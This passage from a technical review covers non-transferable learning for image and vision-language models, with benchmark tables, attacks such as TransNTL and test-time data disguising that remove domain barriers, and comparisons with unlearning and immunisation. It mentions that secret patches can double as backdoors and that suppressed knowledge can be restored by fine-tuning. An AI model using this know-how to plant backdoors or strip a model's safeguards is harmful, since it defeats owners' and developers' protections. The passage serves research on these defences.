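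Results in the source-only setting also depend heavily on who runs the test. Three teams tried the original source-only method with MNIST-M as the source, and measured accuracy on MNIST:

| Team | Ordinary training | Source-only NTL |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 97.0% | 14.7% |
| Hong, Wang and colleagues | 97.5% | 22.9% |
| Wang, Chi and colleagues | 96.4% | 53.1% |

The gap was even larger with MNIST as the source and digits scanned from envelopes as the target. The original team reported that accuracy fell from 86.4% to 13.8%, whereas Wang, Chi and colleagues found that it fell from 86.2% to only 71.1%. They say they ran the method without patches, which are faint patterns added to images. But the original paper describes patches only for its two applications, not for this experiment, so their absence may not explain the difference. Both teams that reported weaker results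 were promoting competing methods. Even so, the original source-only figures are best read as what the method can achieve in favourable conditions.

### Wrong labels instead of large errors

DSO also trains the model on the stand-in data with wrong labels, instead of maximising the error. Each image gets the label of the class after its true one, and images from the last class get the label of the first. If the owner has unlabelled images from the target domain, a variant called TDSO applies the same shift to the model's own predictions for them. With webcam photographs as the source, TDSO lowered accuracy on the two related domains by an average of 94 points, compared with 64.5 for DSO.

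Hong, Xiang and Liu write that methods of this kind, which minimise a substitute loss, always converge better than those that maximise an error. Like gradient ascent on a language model, maximising an error pushes hardest on answers the model has already unlearned, and only a cap can stop it. When training instead minimises the error on a wrong label, the push is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives that label. Once q reaches 0.99, this factor is only 0.01 and the weights settle. The substitute loss can't fall below zero, so training has an end point.

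A model trained to give wrong labels can still reveal the right ones. If it always answers with the true class plus one, its accuracy is 0%, but anyone who notices the pattern can subtract one and recover every correct answer. Wang, Chi and colleagues reply that users don't know the rule, and that random wrong labels also work. But with ten classes, a model that learns random wrong labels well gives about one ninth of the probability to each wrong class and almost none to the right one, so a user who sees the probabilities could pick the least likely class. Training for equal probabilities across all classes is safer, and is an option in SOPHON, a later method aimed at fine-tuning.

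### Separating style from content

Pushing two domains apart doesn't determine which features the model uses to distinguish them. Hong, Wang and colleagues imagine a wildlife park that trains a model on pictures of its camels and sheep and doesn't want a zoo to use it. In the park, camels usually stand in desert and sheep on grass. The model could satisfy an NTL loss by recognising desert and grass in the park's pictures and misclassifying the animals themselves in the zoo's. It would then fail on a park camel photographed on grass, and might work on a zoo camel with desert behind it.

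Their method, H-NTL, first separates what an image shows, its content, from how it looks, its style:

1. Train two encoders, one for content and one for style. The content must be enough to predict the class and the style enough to predict the domain, and the two together must be enough to reconstruct the image.
2. Freeze both encoders and the classifier c that predicts the class from content.
3. Train the final model f to match c's output for the content of source images, and c's output for the style of target images.

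The loss in the third step is

> L = average of ‖f(xₛ) − c(content of xₛ)‖² + λ × average of ‖f(xₜ) − c(style of xₜ)‖²

where xₛ is a source image and xₜ a target image. On target images, f learns to give whatever answer the classifier gives when it receives only the style, which should have little to do with the animal. Like DSO, H-NTL minimises a distance to a fixed goal and needs no cap.

These are some of the results that Hong, Wang and colleagues report, with source accuracy first and target accuracy second:

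| Task | Ordinary training | Original NTL | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product photographs to clip art, known target | 75.6% / 31.6% | 74.1% / 22.3% | 76.4% / 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL10, small images, known target | 81.1% / 61.6% | 79.8% / 49.6% | 80.6% / 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL10, larger images, source only | 86.6% / 67.6% | 84.7% / 47.2% | 86.6% / 9.8% |

STL10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes. On simple digits, the two methods' results were much closer when the target was known. In the known-target tests, training f to match the content of target images as well left target accuracy at or above the ordinary level, so the style half of the loss is what stops the transfer.

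H-NTL assumes that style is a poor predictor of class in the target domain. If the zoo kept all its camels on sand and all its sheep on grass, a model trained on style would still identify the animals there.

### A compact isolation domain

In *Model Barrier*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that the discrepancy measure neglects outliers because it compares averages, and that this leaves the boundary around the source domain too loose. Their method, CUTI-domain, adds an artificial third domain between the source and the target and trains the model to fail there too.

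The artificial domain combines target content with source style. Inside an image network, each layer produces many channels, each of which responds to a certain pattern. Wang, Wang and colleagues take a channel's mean μ and spread σ over a source image as a summary of its style. They start with a target image and, after each of the network's five blocks, change its features f to

> f × a(σ) + b(μ)

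where a and b are small learned transformations. Leaving those out, suppose a channel has the values 1 and 3 for the target image, and the source has a spread of 0.5 and a mean of 4. The new values are 4.5 and 5.5. The pattern of high and low values is the same, but its level and contrast now come partly from the source.

Training alternates between two losses, both of which lower the model's error on the source domain. The loss used on even-numbered passes through the data also raises the error on the artificial domain, and the loss used on odd-numbered passes raises it on the real target. The artificial examples are harder cases than the target images because they look more like the source, so learning to fail on them should move the boundary of where the model works closer to the source domain. If the target is unknown, the method starts from generated images and from source images given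 random styles. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented a successor to this method, CUPI-Domain, in *Say No to Freeloader*.

CUTI-domain trains on harder examples, but it still maximises an error and its published loss has no cap, so it lacks the stability of a substitute loss.

### Proving ownership and authorising data

Wang, Xu and colleagues designed two applications for NTL, and both rely on a patch. They create the patch by adding a fixed amount, between 20 and 100 out of 255, to the red value of every pixel in an even-numbered row or column. The pattern is faint and has little effect on an ordinary network.

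For ownership verification, the source domain is the normal images and the target domain is the same images with the patch. An owner who suspects that a competitor has copied the model tests the competitor's model on both kinds. On CIFAR-10, the NTL model scored 88.9% on normal images and 14.8% on patched ones, while an ordinary model scored 89.2% and 81.7%. A much lower score on patched images therefore suggests that the competitor's model is a copy.

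Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether a thief could remove this behaviour, trying six methods on eight image collections. Four involved fine-tuning for 200 passes over 30% of the original training data, one wrote a second watermark over the first, and one deleted 70% of the weights. Accuracy on patched images never rose above 16.3%. Deleting weights also made the model less useful to a thief, lowering accuracy on normal house-number photographs from 89.0% to 56.7%. Later attacks on NTL models have been more successful.

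Wang, Xu and colleagues don't show that the patch is unique or impossible to forge, and they leave this problem for future work. This weakens the test as evidence in a dispute, because somebody could look for a faint pattern that happens to confuse a competitor's model and then claim to have put it there. An owner would need to show that they chose the pattern before the dispute.

Applicability authorisation reverses the roles, so the patched source images become the source domain and everything else becomes the target, including the same images without the patch and generated neighbours with and without it. The model then works only on data that carries the owner's patch. With MNIST as the source, accuracy was 98.5% on patched MNIST digits and 13.0% on average everywhere else.

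Wang, Chi and colleagues object that an attacker could copy the patch onto unauthorised images. In the original experiments, this usually failed when the stamped digits came from other collections. The highest accuracy was 42.7%, from a model trained for stamped MNIST-M digits and tested on stamped MNIST digits. But the objection holds for images of the same kind as the authorised ones. Anyone who learns the pattern can stamp their own MNIST digits and get the full 98.5%, so for these images the patch restricts use only while the pattern stays secret.

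A malicious developer could use the same technique to plant a backdoor, so that a model works normally until its input contains a secret pattern. Zeng and Lu warn of this risk, as do Wang, Xu and colleagues.

### From restricted models to restricted data

Of the 11 methods that Hong, Xiang and Liu compare, only UNTL handles text. The others are for classifying or generating images. More recent work has applied NTL to models that connect images with language.

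*Authorize-on-Demand* (2026) proposes a way to switch a vision-language model's authorised domain after training, and tests the original NTL on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The domains were Amazon product pictures, photographs from a good digital camera and webcam images, all showing office objects. With Amazon pictures as the source, accuracy on the digital-camera photographs fell from 87.5% to 10.0%, while source accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 77.6%. NTL can evidently block transfer between two similar domains in one direction but not the other. With digital-camera photographs as the source, accuracy on webcam images fell from 98.8% to 8.8%, but with webcam images as the source, accuracy on the digital-camera photographs fell only from 92.5% to 91.3%.

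*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) restricts the data instead of the model. It alters an image so that one authorised model can still read it and others can't, and calls the result a non-transferable example. The method requires no retraining, and the person releasing the image doesn't need to know which other models exist.

The method relies on the fact that a network's first layer barely responds to some changes in its input. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, the authorised model's first layer computes x₁ + x₂, and another model's computes x₁ − x₂. Adding 5 to the first pixel and subtracting 5 from the second leaves the authorised model's sum unchanged but shifts the other model's result by 10. For a real model, the procedure is:

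1. Write the first layer as a matrix W, and use a singular value decomposition to find how strongly it responds to each direction in the input.
2. Keep the k directions in which the response is at most a small threshold τ.
3. Add random noise in those directions only.

If the noise has length r, the authorised model's first-layer output changes by at most τr. Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove a bound for any other model. Let σ be the size of the noise in each direction, s′ the weakest response among the directions to which the other model is sensitive, and α a measure, between 0 and 1, of how far those directions overlap with the noise. Then

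> (other model's change) − (authorised model's change) ≥ cασs′ − τ√(kσ² + t)

with probability at least 1 − 2kσ⁴/t² − c√(2/π), where c and t are numbers one can choose. With 100 directions, σ = 1, t = 50 and c = 0.1, the probability is at least 84%. The right-hand side is positive only if αs′ is more than about 122 times τ, so the bound is useful only when the authorised model hardly responds to the noise at all. It also limits changes inside the network and doesn't directly guarantee wrong answers.

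The experiments show a much clearer separation between the authorised network and others. On ImageNet, the network ResNet-50 scored 80.3% on normal images and 80.2% on images altered for it, while four other networks scored 0.1% or less on the altered images. Networks with the same design as the authorised one but different weights also failed. The weakest case was SwinV2, whose accuracy fell from 80.9% on normal images to 71.7% on images altered for it, while another network still classified 12.9% of those altered images correctly.

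The method also worked on small vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. When images were altered for InternVL3, its score on a broad test went from 72.7% to 72.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 78.8% to 18.3%. Altering an image takes about a tenth of a millisecond. People can't read the altered images either, so the method suits data sent to a machine but not pictures meant for publication.

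Wang, Ma and colleagues gave attackers correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images altered with noise and let them fine-tune five networks for three passes over the data. All five networks stayed near 10% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. A network trained to remove the noise made almost no progress. The information needed to classify the images must still be there, because the authorised model can use it. That model's first layer filters out the noise with a fixed calculation. Another network could in principle learn the same calculation, so three passes is a rather short test.

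The protection also depends on keeping the authorised model's weights secret. Anyone who has them can run the model on the altered images, or work out the noisy directions from its first layer. The experiments used only publicly available networks, which is fine for measuring the effect but would leave the images unprotected in real use. Non-transferable examples therefore suit a company that hosts its own private model, whereas NTL is meant to keep its restriction in place even after other people have the weights.

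## How well the barriers between domains hold

Papers on non-transferable learning methods use different networks, data and settings, so their results are hard to compare. Few test thoroughly whether the barrier survives further training. Of the 11 papers that Hong, Xiang and Liu survey, four test further training on the source domain, three test it on the target domain, and none test both. Hong, Xiang and Liu therefore built a benchmark, NTLBench, which runs the same tests on five methods before and after further training.

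### Five methods under the same conditions

The five methods are the original NTL, CUTI-domain, its successor CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. SOPHON is the only one whose inventors wanted it to withstand fine-tuning on the target domain. Hong, Xiang and Liu ran all five on nine datasets, which range from digits to photographs, paintings and sketches. They tried five settings for each method and kept the one with the best combined score:

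> combined score = (source accuracy + (100% − target accuracy)) / 2

The table gives source accuracy first and target accuracy second. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects, and DomainNet has 345 classes of pictures in six styles.

| Training | CIFAR-10 and STL10 | Office-Home | DomainNet | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% / 65.7% | 66.4% / 36.9% | 45.6% / 9.9% | 83.0% / 43.0% |
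| NTL | 83.9% / 9.9% | 64.8% / 32.4% | 7.6% / 1.4% | 76.3% / 14.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% / 10.7% | 56.7% / 17.8% | 14.0% / 2.0% | 76.9% / 12.2% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0% / 11.3% | 11.6% / 2.3% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 69.6% / 10.4% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% / 9.9% | 51.1% / 17.0% | 33.3% / 2.1% | 79.0% / 15.3% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% / 24.8% | 45.9% / 17.6% | 30.1% / 2.5% | 74.4% / 18.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and STL10, NTL works much as originally reported. Target accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and source accuracy falls by about 4 points. On Office-Home, NTL keeps its source accuracy but barely lowers target accuracy, while CUPI-domain blocks the target by ruining the network. On DomainNet, NTL's source accuracy falls from 45.6% to 7.6%. The ordinary network was only 9.9% accurate on the target, so there was little to gain from restricting it.

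The combined score partly hides this failure, because a network that gets everything wrong still scores 50%. On DomainNet, ordinary training scores about 68%, which is higher than all five methods, including H-NTL at 65.6% and NTL at 53.1%. CUTI-domain has the best average over the nine datasets, but leads H-NTL by only half a point.

*Authorize-on-Demand* uses a stricter score:

> score = source accuracy × (points lost on the target − points lost on the source)

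An unrestricted network and a useless one both score zero. On DomainNet, NTL would score 0.076 × (8.6 − 38.0), or about −2.2, which is correctly below zero because NTL did worse there than leaving the network unrestricted.

One possible cause of the collapse is that the same weights must succeed on one domain and fail on another, and a small network has little capacity for both on a hard dataset. In *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) list this reliance on one shared network among the main weaknesses of current methods. They also criticise these methods because retraining the whole network takes a lot of computation and the network runs slowly afterwards.

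### Training the restricted models further

Hong, Xiang and Liu next took the models for CIFAR-10 and STL10 and trained them further, using 10% as much data as the original training set. They considered people with only source data, with labelled target data, and with unlabelled target data. The table shows the highest target accuracy that any technique reached in each case. For comparison, an ordinary network reaches 65.7% without training on the target.

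| Method | Before | Source data, ordinary fine-tuning | Source data, TransNTL | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 10.0% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 10.9% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 16.2% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 38.1% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |

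Most of the barriers held after ordinary fine-tuning on the source domain. SOPHON was the main exception. Fine-tuning raised its poor source accuracy from 69.5% to 82.2%, but also let more of the ability transfer to the target domain.

*Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) had already introduced TransNTL, a method for removing these barriers. It also uses only source data, yet in NTLBench it raised target accuracy to between 44.3% and 63.7%, and no model lost more than 3.8 points of source accuracy. Hong, Shen and Liu developed TransNTL by studying NTL and CUTI-domain, but it also worked against H-NTL and SOPHON, which train towards a substitute goal instead of maximising an error. This suggests that the weakness is general.

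Retraining only the network's last layer on labelled target data raised no model's target accuracy by more than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the barriers also depend on layers before the final classifier. It holds even for CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain and H-NTL, whose losses act only on the network's outputs and do not explicitly separate the domains' features.

Retraining the whole network was far more effective. It raised target accuracy to 72.9% even with SOPHON, which is meant to prevent this, though SOPHON's barrier on these images was incomplete from the start.

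CUTI-domain seems to have resisted best, at 15.9%, but its source accuracy fell to 13.3% in the same run. The further training wrecked the network, and better-chosen training might not have. The last column of the table supports this, since unlabelled images brought the same model to 63.8%. Someone with labelled images could ignore the labels, so 15.9% can't be the highest accuracy achievable with labelled data.

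The published results also don't include, as a control, a fresh network trained on the same labelled target images. Someone with those images could train one themselves, so the restricted model is worth taking only if it does better. Without the fresh network's score, it's unclear how much of H-NTL's 53.3%, for example, comes from the restricted model.

**Unlabelled target data.** Source-free domain adaptation techniques adjust a trained model to a new domain without labels or the original training data. A hospital might use one to adapt a diagnostic model to a new scanner. Hong, Xiang and Liu appear to have been the first to try these techniques on non-transferable models, and at least one of the six they tested partly restored every model's accuracy on the target domain.

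These results are more revealing than those with labels because a network can't learn from unlabelled pictures which ones are called aeroplanes. Most of the recovered accuracy must therefore come from what the restricted model had already learned. One of the six techniques also uses an outside vision-language model, but other techniques gave the best results for four of the methods, and one did almost as well for H-NTL. The model needs what it learned about aeroplanes to recognise them in the source domain, so the barrier only stops it from applying this in other domains.

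No single technique worked on every method. The technique that brought CUTI-domain to 63.8% brought H-NTL to only 20.1%, and the one that did best on SOPHON had no effect on CUPI-domain. Someone without labels would have trouble telling which attempt had succeeded, though a few dozen labelled images would probably be enough to tell.

A barrier can fail even when the model's weights are private. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on the target domain by up to 55.7 points on models they could only query.

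### Damage around the source domain

Non-transferable learning (NTL) with a known target should leave the model's behaviour on all other data roughly unchanged. Hong, Shen and Liu tested this on images from neither domain, using networks trained to classify plain MNIST digits and to fail on MNIST-M, the digits with busy backgrounds. When they added moderate random noise to the plain digits, an ordinary network still classified 95.6% of them correctly. The NTL network classified 66.1% correctly, and the CUTI-domain network 9.1%, which is no better than guessing. The pattern was the same for photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained to fail on. Accuracy was 37.9% for the ordinary network, 12.3% for the NTL network and 10.0% for the CUTI-domain network.

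The restricted networks gave almost all target images the same label, with very high confidence. They also tended to give that label to slightly altered source images.

Hong, Shen and Liu trace this to how sensitive each behaviour is to small changes in the weights. On the source domain, the loss has a narrow minimum, so a small change sharply increases the error. On the target domain, the loss is much flatter, so the network still fails after such changes. Behaviour in a flat region usually generalises better to new data. The network's failure therefore extends to a wider range of images than its good performance, which is confined to images very close to the source images it trained on.

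A barrier can fall without any target data because the network fails on the forbidden domain in the same way it fails on altered source images, so repairing the second failure largely repairs the first. An experiment that added the parts of TransNTL one at a time supports this explanation. With CIFAR-10 as the source and STL10 as the target, ordinary fine-tuning left the NTL network's target accuracy at 10.1%. Repairing the damage around the source domain raised it to 44.8%, and also flattening the source loss raised it to 49.7%.

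The finding weakens ownership tests, in which an owner checks whether a model fails on images with a secret patch. In one test on VisDA, a collection of computer-rendered objects and photographs, a CUTI-domain network scored 95.1% on normal images and 17.6% on patched ones. After TransNTL, it scored 90.3% and 89.3%, so the owner would find nothing. On CIFAR-10, the gap between normal and patched images shrank from about 76 points to 29. An ordinary network has a gap of 25 points on CIFAR-10, so a gap of 29 would be weak evidence of copying.

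Wang, Xu and colleagues reported "robust resistance" to six ways of removing the patch behaviour. But on VisDA, Hong, Shen and Liu found that even a general-purpose fine-tuning technique for removing backdoors raised the CUTI-domain network's accuracy on patched images to 83.2%. The technique reduced accuracy on normal images by 7.6 points, more than TransNTL did.

### Repairing the damage before release

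Hong, Shen and Liu's remedy is for the owner to prevent the damage during the original training. They add a penalty whenever the network answers differently on an altered source image than on the original, and they apply it to CUTI-domain, which was the easier of their two methods to undo. The table shows target accuracy before and after TransNTL:

| Source and target | CUTI-domain | With the remedy |
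|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL10 | 9.9% → 62.3% | 10.0% → 10.0% |
| VisDA, rendered images to photographs | 10.3% → 31.2% | 7.0% → 23.6% |

The remedy had little effect on source accuracy before further training, lowering it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and raising it by 2.1 points on VisDA. It worked completely on CIFAR-10 but not on VisDA. An ordinary network's target accuracy on VisDA is only 34.0%, so TransNTL still restored most of the accuracy that the barrier had removed.

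These tests used the same kind of further training that the remedy was designed to resist. They don't show whether it would help against training on target data, labelled or not, and NTLBench doesn't include the remedy.

The remedy would also be awkward to combine with source-only training. In that setting H-NTL, for instance, makes the network fail on blurred source images, while the remedy would train it to succeed on some of them. An owner would have to decide which alterations still count as the source domain. Counting more of them makes the barrier harder to undo but lets the model work on more data.

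### Beyond small images and shared labels

NTLBench's software can run newer networks, but its main published results all come from VGG-13, a design from 2014, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The results for further training come only from CIFAR-10 and STL10, so they don't show how well a barrier between, say, photographs and sketches would survive further training.

*Authorize-on-Demand* widened the comparison in March 2026 by adapting the same five methods to the vision-language model CLIP. One of its datasets, Mini-DomainNet, has 126 classes in four of DomainNet's styles. The table gives the percentage points lost on the source and then on the target:

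| Method | VGG-13 on DomainNet | CLIP on Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| NTL | 38.0 / 8.6 | 1.0 / 50.5 |
| CUTI-domain | 31.7 / 7.9 | 2.2 / 63.3 |
| CUPI-domain | 44.9 / 9.7 | 1.4 / 64.9 |
| H-NTL | 12.3 / 7.8 | 16.7 / 74.4 |
| SOPHON | 15.6 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 48.5 |

With CLIP, plain NTL no longer destroys performance on the source domain. H-NTL preserved source performance best on VGG-13 but worst on CLIP, where it lost 38.7 points when sketches were the source. A ranking of methods on one kind of network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ and CLIP starts with far more general knowledge. That knowledge also means a barrier has more transfer to block. On Office-Home, CLIP trained in the ordinary way on art scored 89.8% on product photographs, higher than on art itself.

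The paper's own method, AoD-IP, lost only 0.3 points on the source domain but 69.8 on the target. It adds an "unauthorised" class so that the model can reject an image instead of mislabelling it, and the owner issues a digital credential for each permitted domain. But the main experiments involve no further training, and the paper treats credential theft and reverse engineering as separate problems. AoD-IP also protects only the owner's additions to CLIP and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. Those weights are public, so someone the barrier stops could adapt the original CLIP to the forbidden domain.

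Both comparisons use the same classes in the source and the target. An owner may be more worried about somebody adapting a model to a different task, with different labels. Of the methods in Hong, Xiang and Liu's survey, only SOPHON and ArchLock cover this case. ArchLock searches for network designs that transfer badly.

Neither comparison includes a language task. Hong, Xiang and Liu suggest that the same methods could protect a language model's safety training, with harmless requests as the source domain and harmful ones as the target, but NTLBench doesn't test this. They also cite evidence that training a language model to handle images can weaken its safety training, so a barrier built for text might fail after such training.

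## Why deletion and non-transfer are different goals

Example deletion and non-transferable learning (NTL) both limit what a model does with certain data, and some of their loss functions have the same form. However, testing one network for both shows that they require different models.

### One network, two tests

In one digit experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and tested it on USPS, a collection of digits scanned from envelopes. The network had never trained on a USPS image, yet it classified 86.4% of them correctly. They trained a second network with NTL, using labelled USPS images as the target domain. It scored 14.5% on USPS and 97.9% on MNIST, compared with the first network's 98.9% on MNIST.

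If the people who wrote the USPS digits asked for them to be deleted, the ordinary network would meet the definition of exact unlearning without any change. It was not trained on those images, so retraining it without them would repeat the original training. But it fails the standard of NTL because it works well on the forbidden domain.

The NTL network fails on USPS, as intended, but the USPS images helped to set its weights. Its retrained reference is the network that the same procedure produces without those images. With no target data, the NTL loss reduces to the ordinary error on the source domain, so the reference is the ordinary network, which scores 86.4% on USPS. Their accuracy on USPS makes the two networks easy to tell apart. If ordinary training produced a network that scores below 50% on USPS once in 1,000 runs, and NTL did so 99 times in 100, certified unlearning with a negligible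 δ would require an ε of at least log 990, or about 6.9, which is far too large to protect anyone.

Properly deleting the USPS images from the NTL network would restore its ability to classify them, because training on those images is what suppressed that ability.

A model can also pass both tests or fail both. Source-only NTL uses no USPS images, so there is nothing to delete. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it still kept the network from classifying those images correctly, though another team found it far less effective. A network trained normally on both collections fails both tests.

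Concept removal is closer to deletion than to non-transfer here. Even if the forget set contains every USPS image, a network trained without them learns the shapes of the digits from MNIST. It would fail only if the concept were something like "the digit 7 in any handwriting" and the sevens in MNIST were also removed.

### When doing badly gives the deletion away

Suppose an owner has trained a network on MNIST and USPS and answers a request to delete the USPS data by pushing accuracy on USPS down to 14.5%. Most networks that can classify MNIST digits score far higher on USPS, so the low score shows that someone deliberately acted on those images. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

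Their definition of forgetting treats doing too badly as an error in its own right. It uses a readout function f, which is anything that someone can compute from a model's weights, such as the error on the deleted images. Forgetting is complete for f when

> KL(values of f after deletion ‖ values of f for models that never saw the forget set) = 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so an error rate far above the reference's violates the definition just as one far below it does.

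In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognise ten celebrities and then tried to delete 100 pictures of one of them. They did the same with 100 CIFAR-10 images from a single class. The table shows the error on the deleted images:

| Model | Celebrities | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retrained reference | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| Removing the class from the network's outputs | 100% | 100% |
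| Golatkar and colleagues' noise method | 8.0% | 23.3% |

Removing the class from the outputs overshoots the reference on both collections. Adding noise mainly to weights that matter little to the retain set comes much closer, but it raised the error on new celebrity pictures from 10.2% to 14.5%.

When every picture of one celebrity was deleted, the reference model retrained without them also got 100% of them wrong, because it had never learned that label. A 100% error rate on the deleted data can therefore match the retrained model exactly for one deletion request but reveal the deletion for another.

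An average error can also hide traces of the deleted data. Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned a network with random labels on the forget set and measured its confidence on those images. A network retrained without the images is less confident about them than the original was. After fine-tuning on random labels, the network's uncertainty about them was concentrated around the level of pure guessing, so they stood out more than before.

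Language models show such traces too. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested four unlearning methods on 258 models and could identify examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy, revealing what a person requesting deletion would want kept private. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifier was over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. This leak is smaller because it reveals that a developer removed something, but not what.

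Matching the reference exactly would remove these traces, but comparing the old and new models can still reveal the deleted data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that extracts deleted data by comparing a language model's outputs before and after exact retraining.

In NTL, conspicuous failure can be the purpose, as with the secret patches that help an owner to recognise a copied model.

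### The four goals side by side

The table adds immunisation, which tries to make fine-tuning towards a forbidden task slow or unsuccessful.

| Goal | What it restricts | Reference model | Data the method needs | Proof | Access the tests assume | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example deletion | The influence of listed training examples | The same training without those examples | Usually the forget set, the retain set or both | Exact for sharded training; certified for convex models and a few deep-network methods | Outputs for most membership tests; certificates also cover people with the weights | Any detectable difference from the reference, in either direction |
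| Concept removal | Everything learned about a topic or behaviour | The same training without any example of it | A sample of the concept and data to preserve | None of closeness to the reference; some narrower bounds | Outputs, or the weights for relearning tests | Knowledge that the reference would lack, or damage to other knowledge |
| NTL | Use of the model on a target domain | Ordinary training for the source; guessing for the target | Source data, usually with target data | No general bound on target accuracy | Outputs at first; weights and some data in later tests | Target accuracy above guessing, or lost source accuracy |
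| Immunisation | Fine-tuning towards a forbidden task | Training from scratch on that task | Samples of the forbidden task and data to preserve | None that covers every way of fine-tuning | Weights and labelled data for the forbidden task | Fine-tuning that is clearly cheaper than starting from scratch |

Some entries under "Proof" are easy to overrate. For instance, the theorems behind NTL don't guarantee wrong answers on the target domain. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that some concept-erasure methods guarantee erasure only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers. A more complex classifier might still detect the concept.

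Data requirements matter most when the goal is privacy. NTL with a known target has to train on the data it restricts. A patient who withdraws their medical records would probably object to the clinic using them again to train the model to fail on them. Deletion methods usually need the records too, but only to remove their influence. The method in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) removes whole classes from image networks without using any of the original training data.

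NTL and immunisation are closely related. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) requires a protected model to do badly on the forbidden domain after any of a range of fine-tuning procedures. NTL is the special case in which the model isn't fine-tuned. Deletion isn't a special case of either, because it doesn't require the model to do badly.

### As if never trained, or worse than never trained

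Chundawat and colleagues propose a measure that puts deletion and immunisation on one scale. They retrain a model on the forgotten classes and count the steps it needs to come within a few percent of the original model's accuracy. The Anamnesis Index is

> index = (steps the unlearned model needs) / (steps the retrained reference needs)

An index of 1 is ideal for deletion. A value far below 1 suggests that the model still holds the information. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) finds this pattern in language models that appear to have forgotten something but recover their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning. A value far above 1 suggests that the method changed the weights so much that the deletion is detectable.

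The goal of immunisation is a value far above 1. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) aims to make adapting the model to a harmful task require so much data or computation that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". Deng and colleagues set nearly the same standard.

Requiring a model to learn a topic as slowly as an untrained network is a much stricter standard than requiring it to learn as slowly as a model that never saw the topic. Suppose that reaching a certain level of skill in virology takes 20 steps for a model whose virology knowledge is only suppressed, 2,000 for a model pretrained on everything except virology, and 2,000,000 for a network with random weights. Dividing each number by 2,000 gives indices of 0.01, 1 and 1,000. The second model learns virology much faster than the random network because it has already learned language and general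 biology. Deletion and concept removal aim for an index of 1, while immunisation aims for 1,000.

Going beyond 1,000 brings no benefit, because an adversary can always discard the model and train another from scratch, as Deng and colleagues note. In practice the limit may be much lower. Henderson and colleagues observe that controlling access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is openly available, and the same is true of immunising it. Training from scratch is realistic for a small image classifier, but few adversaries could afford it for a leading language model, so they would look for another open-weight model first.

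High scores on the index can also mislead. When Chundawat and colleagues removed one class of CIFAR-10 from a small network, their better method scored 0.81 and their simpler one 0.11. On two other networks, the better method scored 211 and 212, which would suggest very strong immunisation, but they call such values anomalous because the retrained reference had reached the target accuracy after a single pass through the data. On one of these networks, accuracy on the remaining classes had also fallen from 84.8% to 56.8%, so some of the slow learning may reflect general damage to the model rather than immunisation against the removed class.

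The right goal for a developer who cares about safety therefore depends on who can fine-tune the model. If the developer hosts the model and nobody else can fine-tune it, it may be enough for the model to behave as if it had never seen virology. If the developer releases the weights and fears that someone will teach the model virology, the model should learn virology more slowly than one that never saw it. This is harder because the model has to stay good at biology without that knowledge helping it learn virology.

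A model that performs poorly on a domain may still learn it quickly. The NTL models in NTLBench did worse on the target domain than a model never trained on it, yet further training on source data alone restored most of the lost accuracy. A developer who checks only whether a model fails on dangerous questions could wrongly conclude that it lacks the dangerous knowledge or that it would resist learning it.

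The Streisand effect matters less for safety than for privacy. A developer can announce that it removed a model's knowledge of nerve agents without harming anyone, but a patient may not want anyone to know that their records were ever in the training data. When the goal is safety, it usually doesn't matter that people can detect the removal, but overshooting the reference is still a problem if it damages the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

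### Do the two fields differ mainly in use?

Hong and colleagues' survey of NTL describes unlearning and NTL as two ways of controlling what a model can do, with "differences in their applications and methodologies". On this view, unlearning is mostly for removing the influence of harmful or sensitive data, and NTL is mostly for preventing unauthorised use and harmful fine-tuning. The survey mentions that an unlearned model should behave as if it had never trained on the selected data, but doesn't treat this as the main difference.

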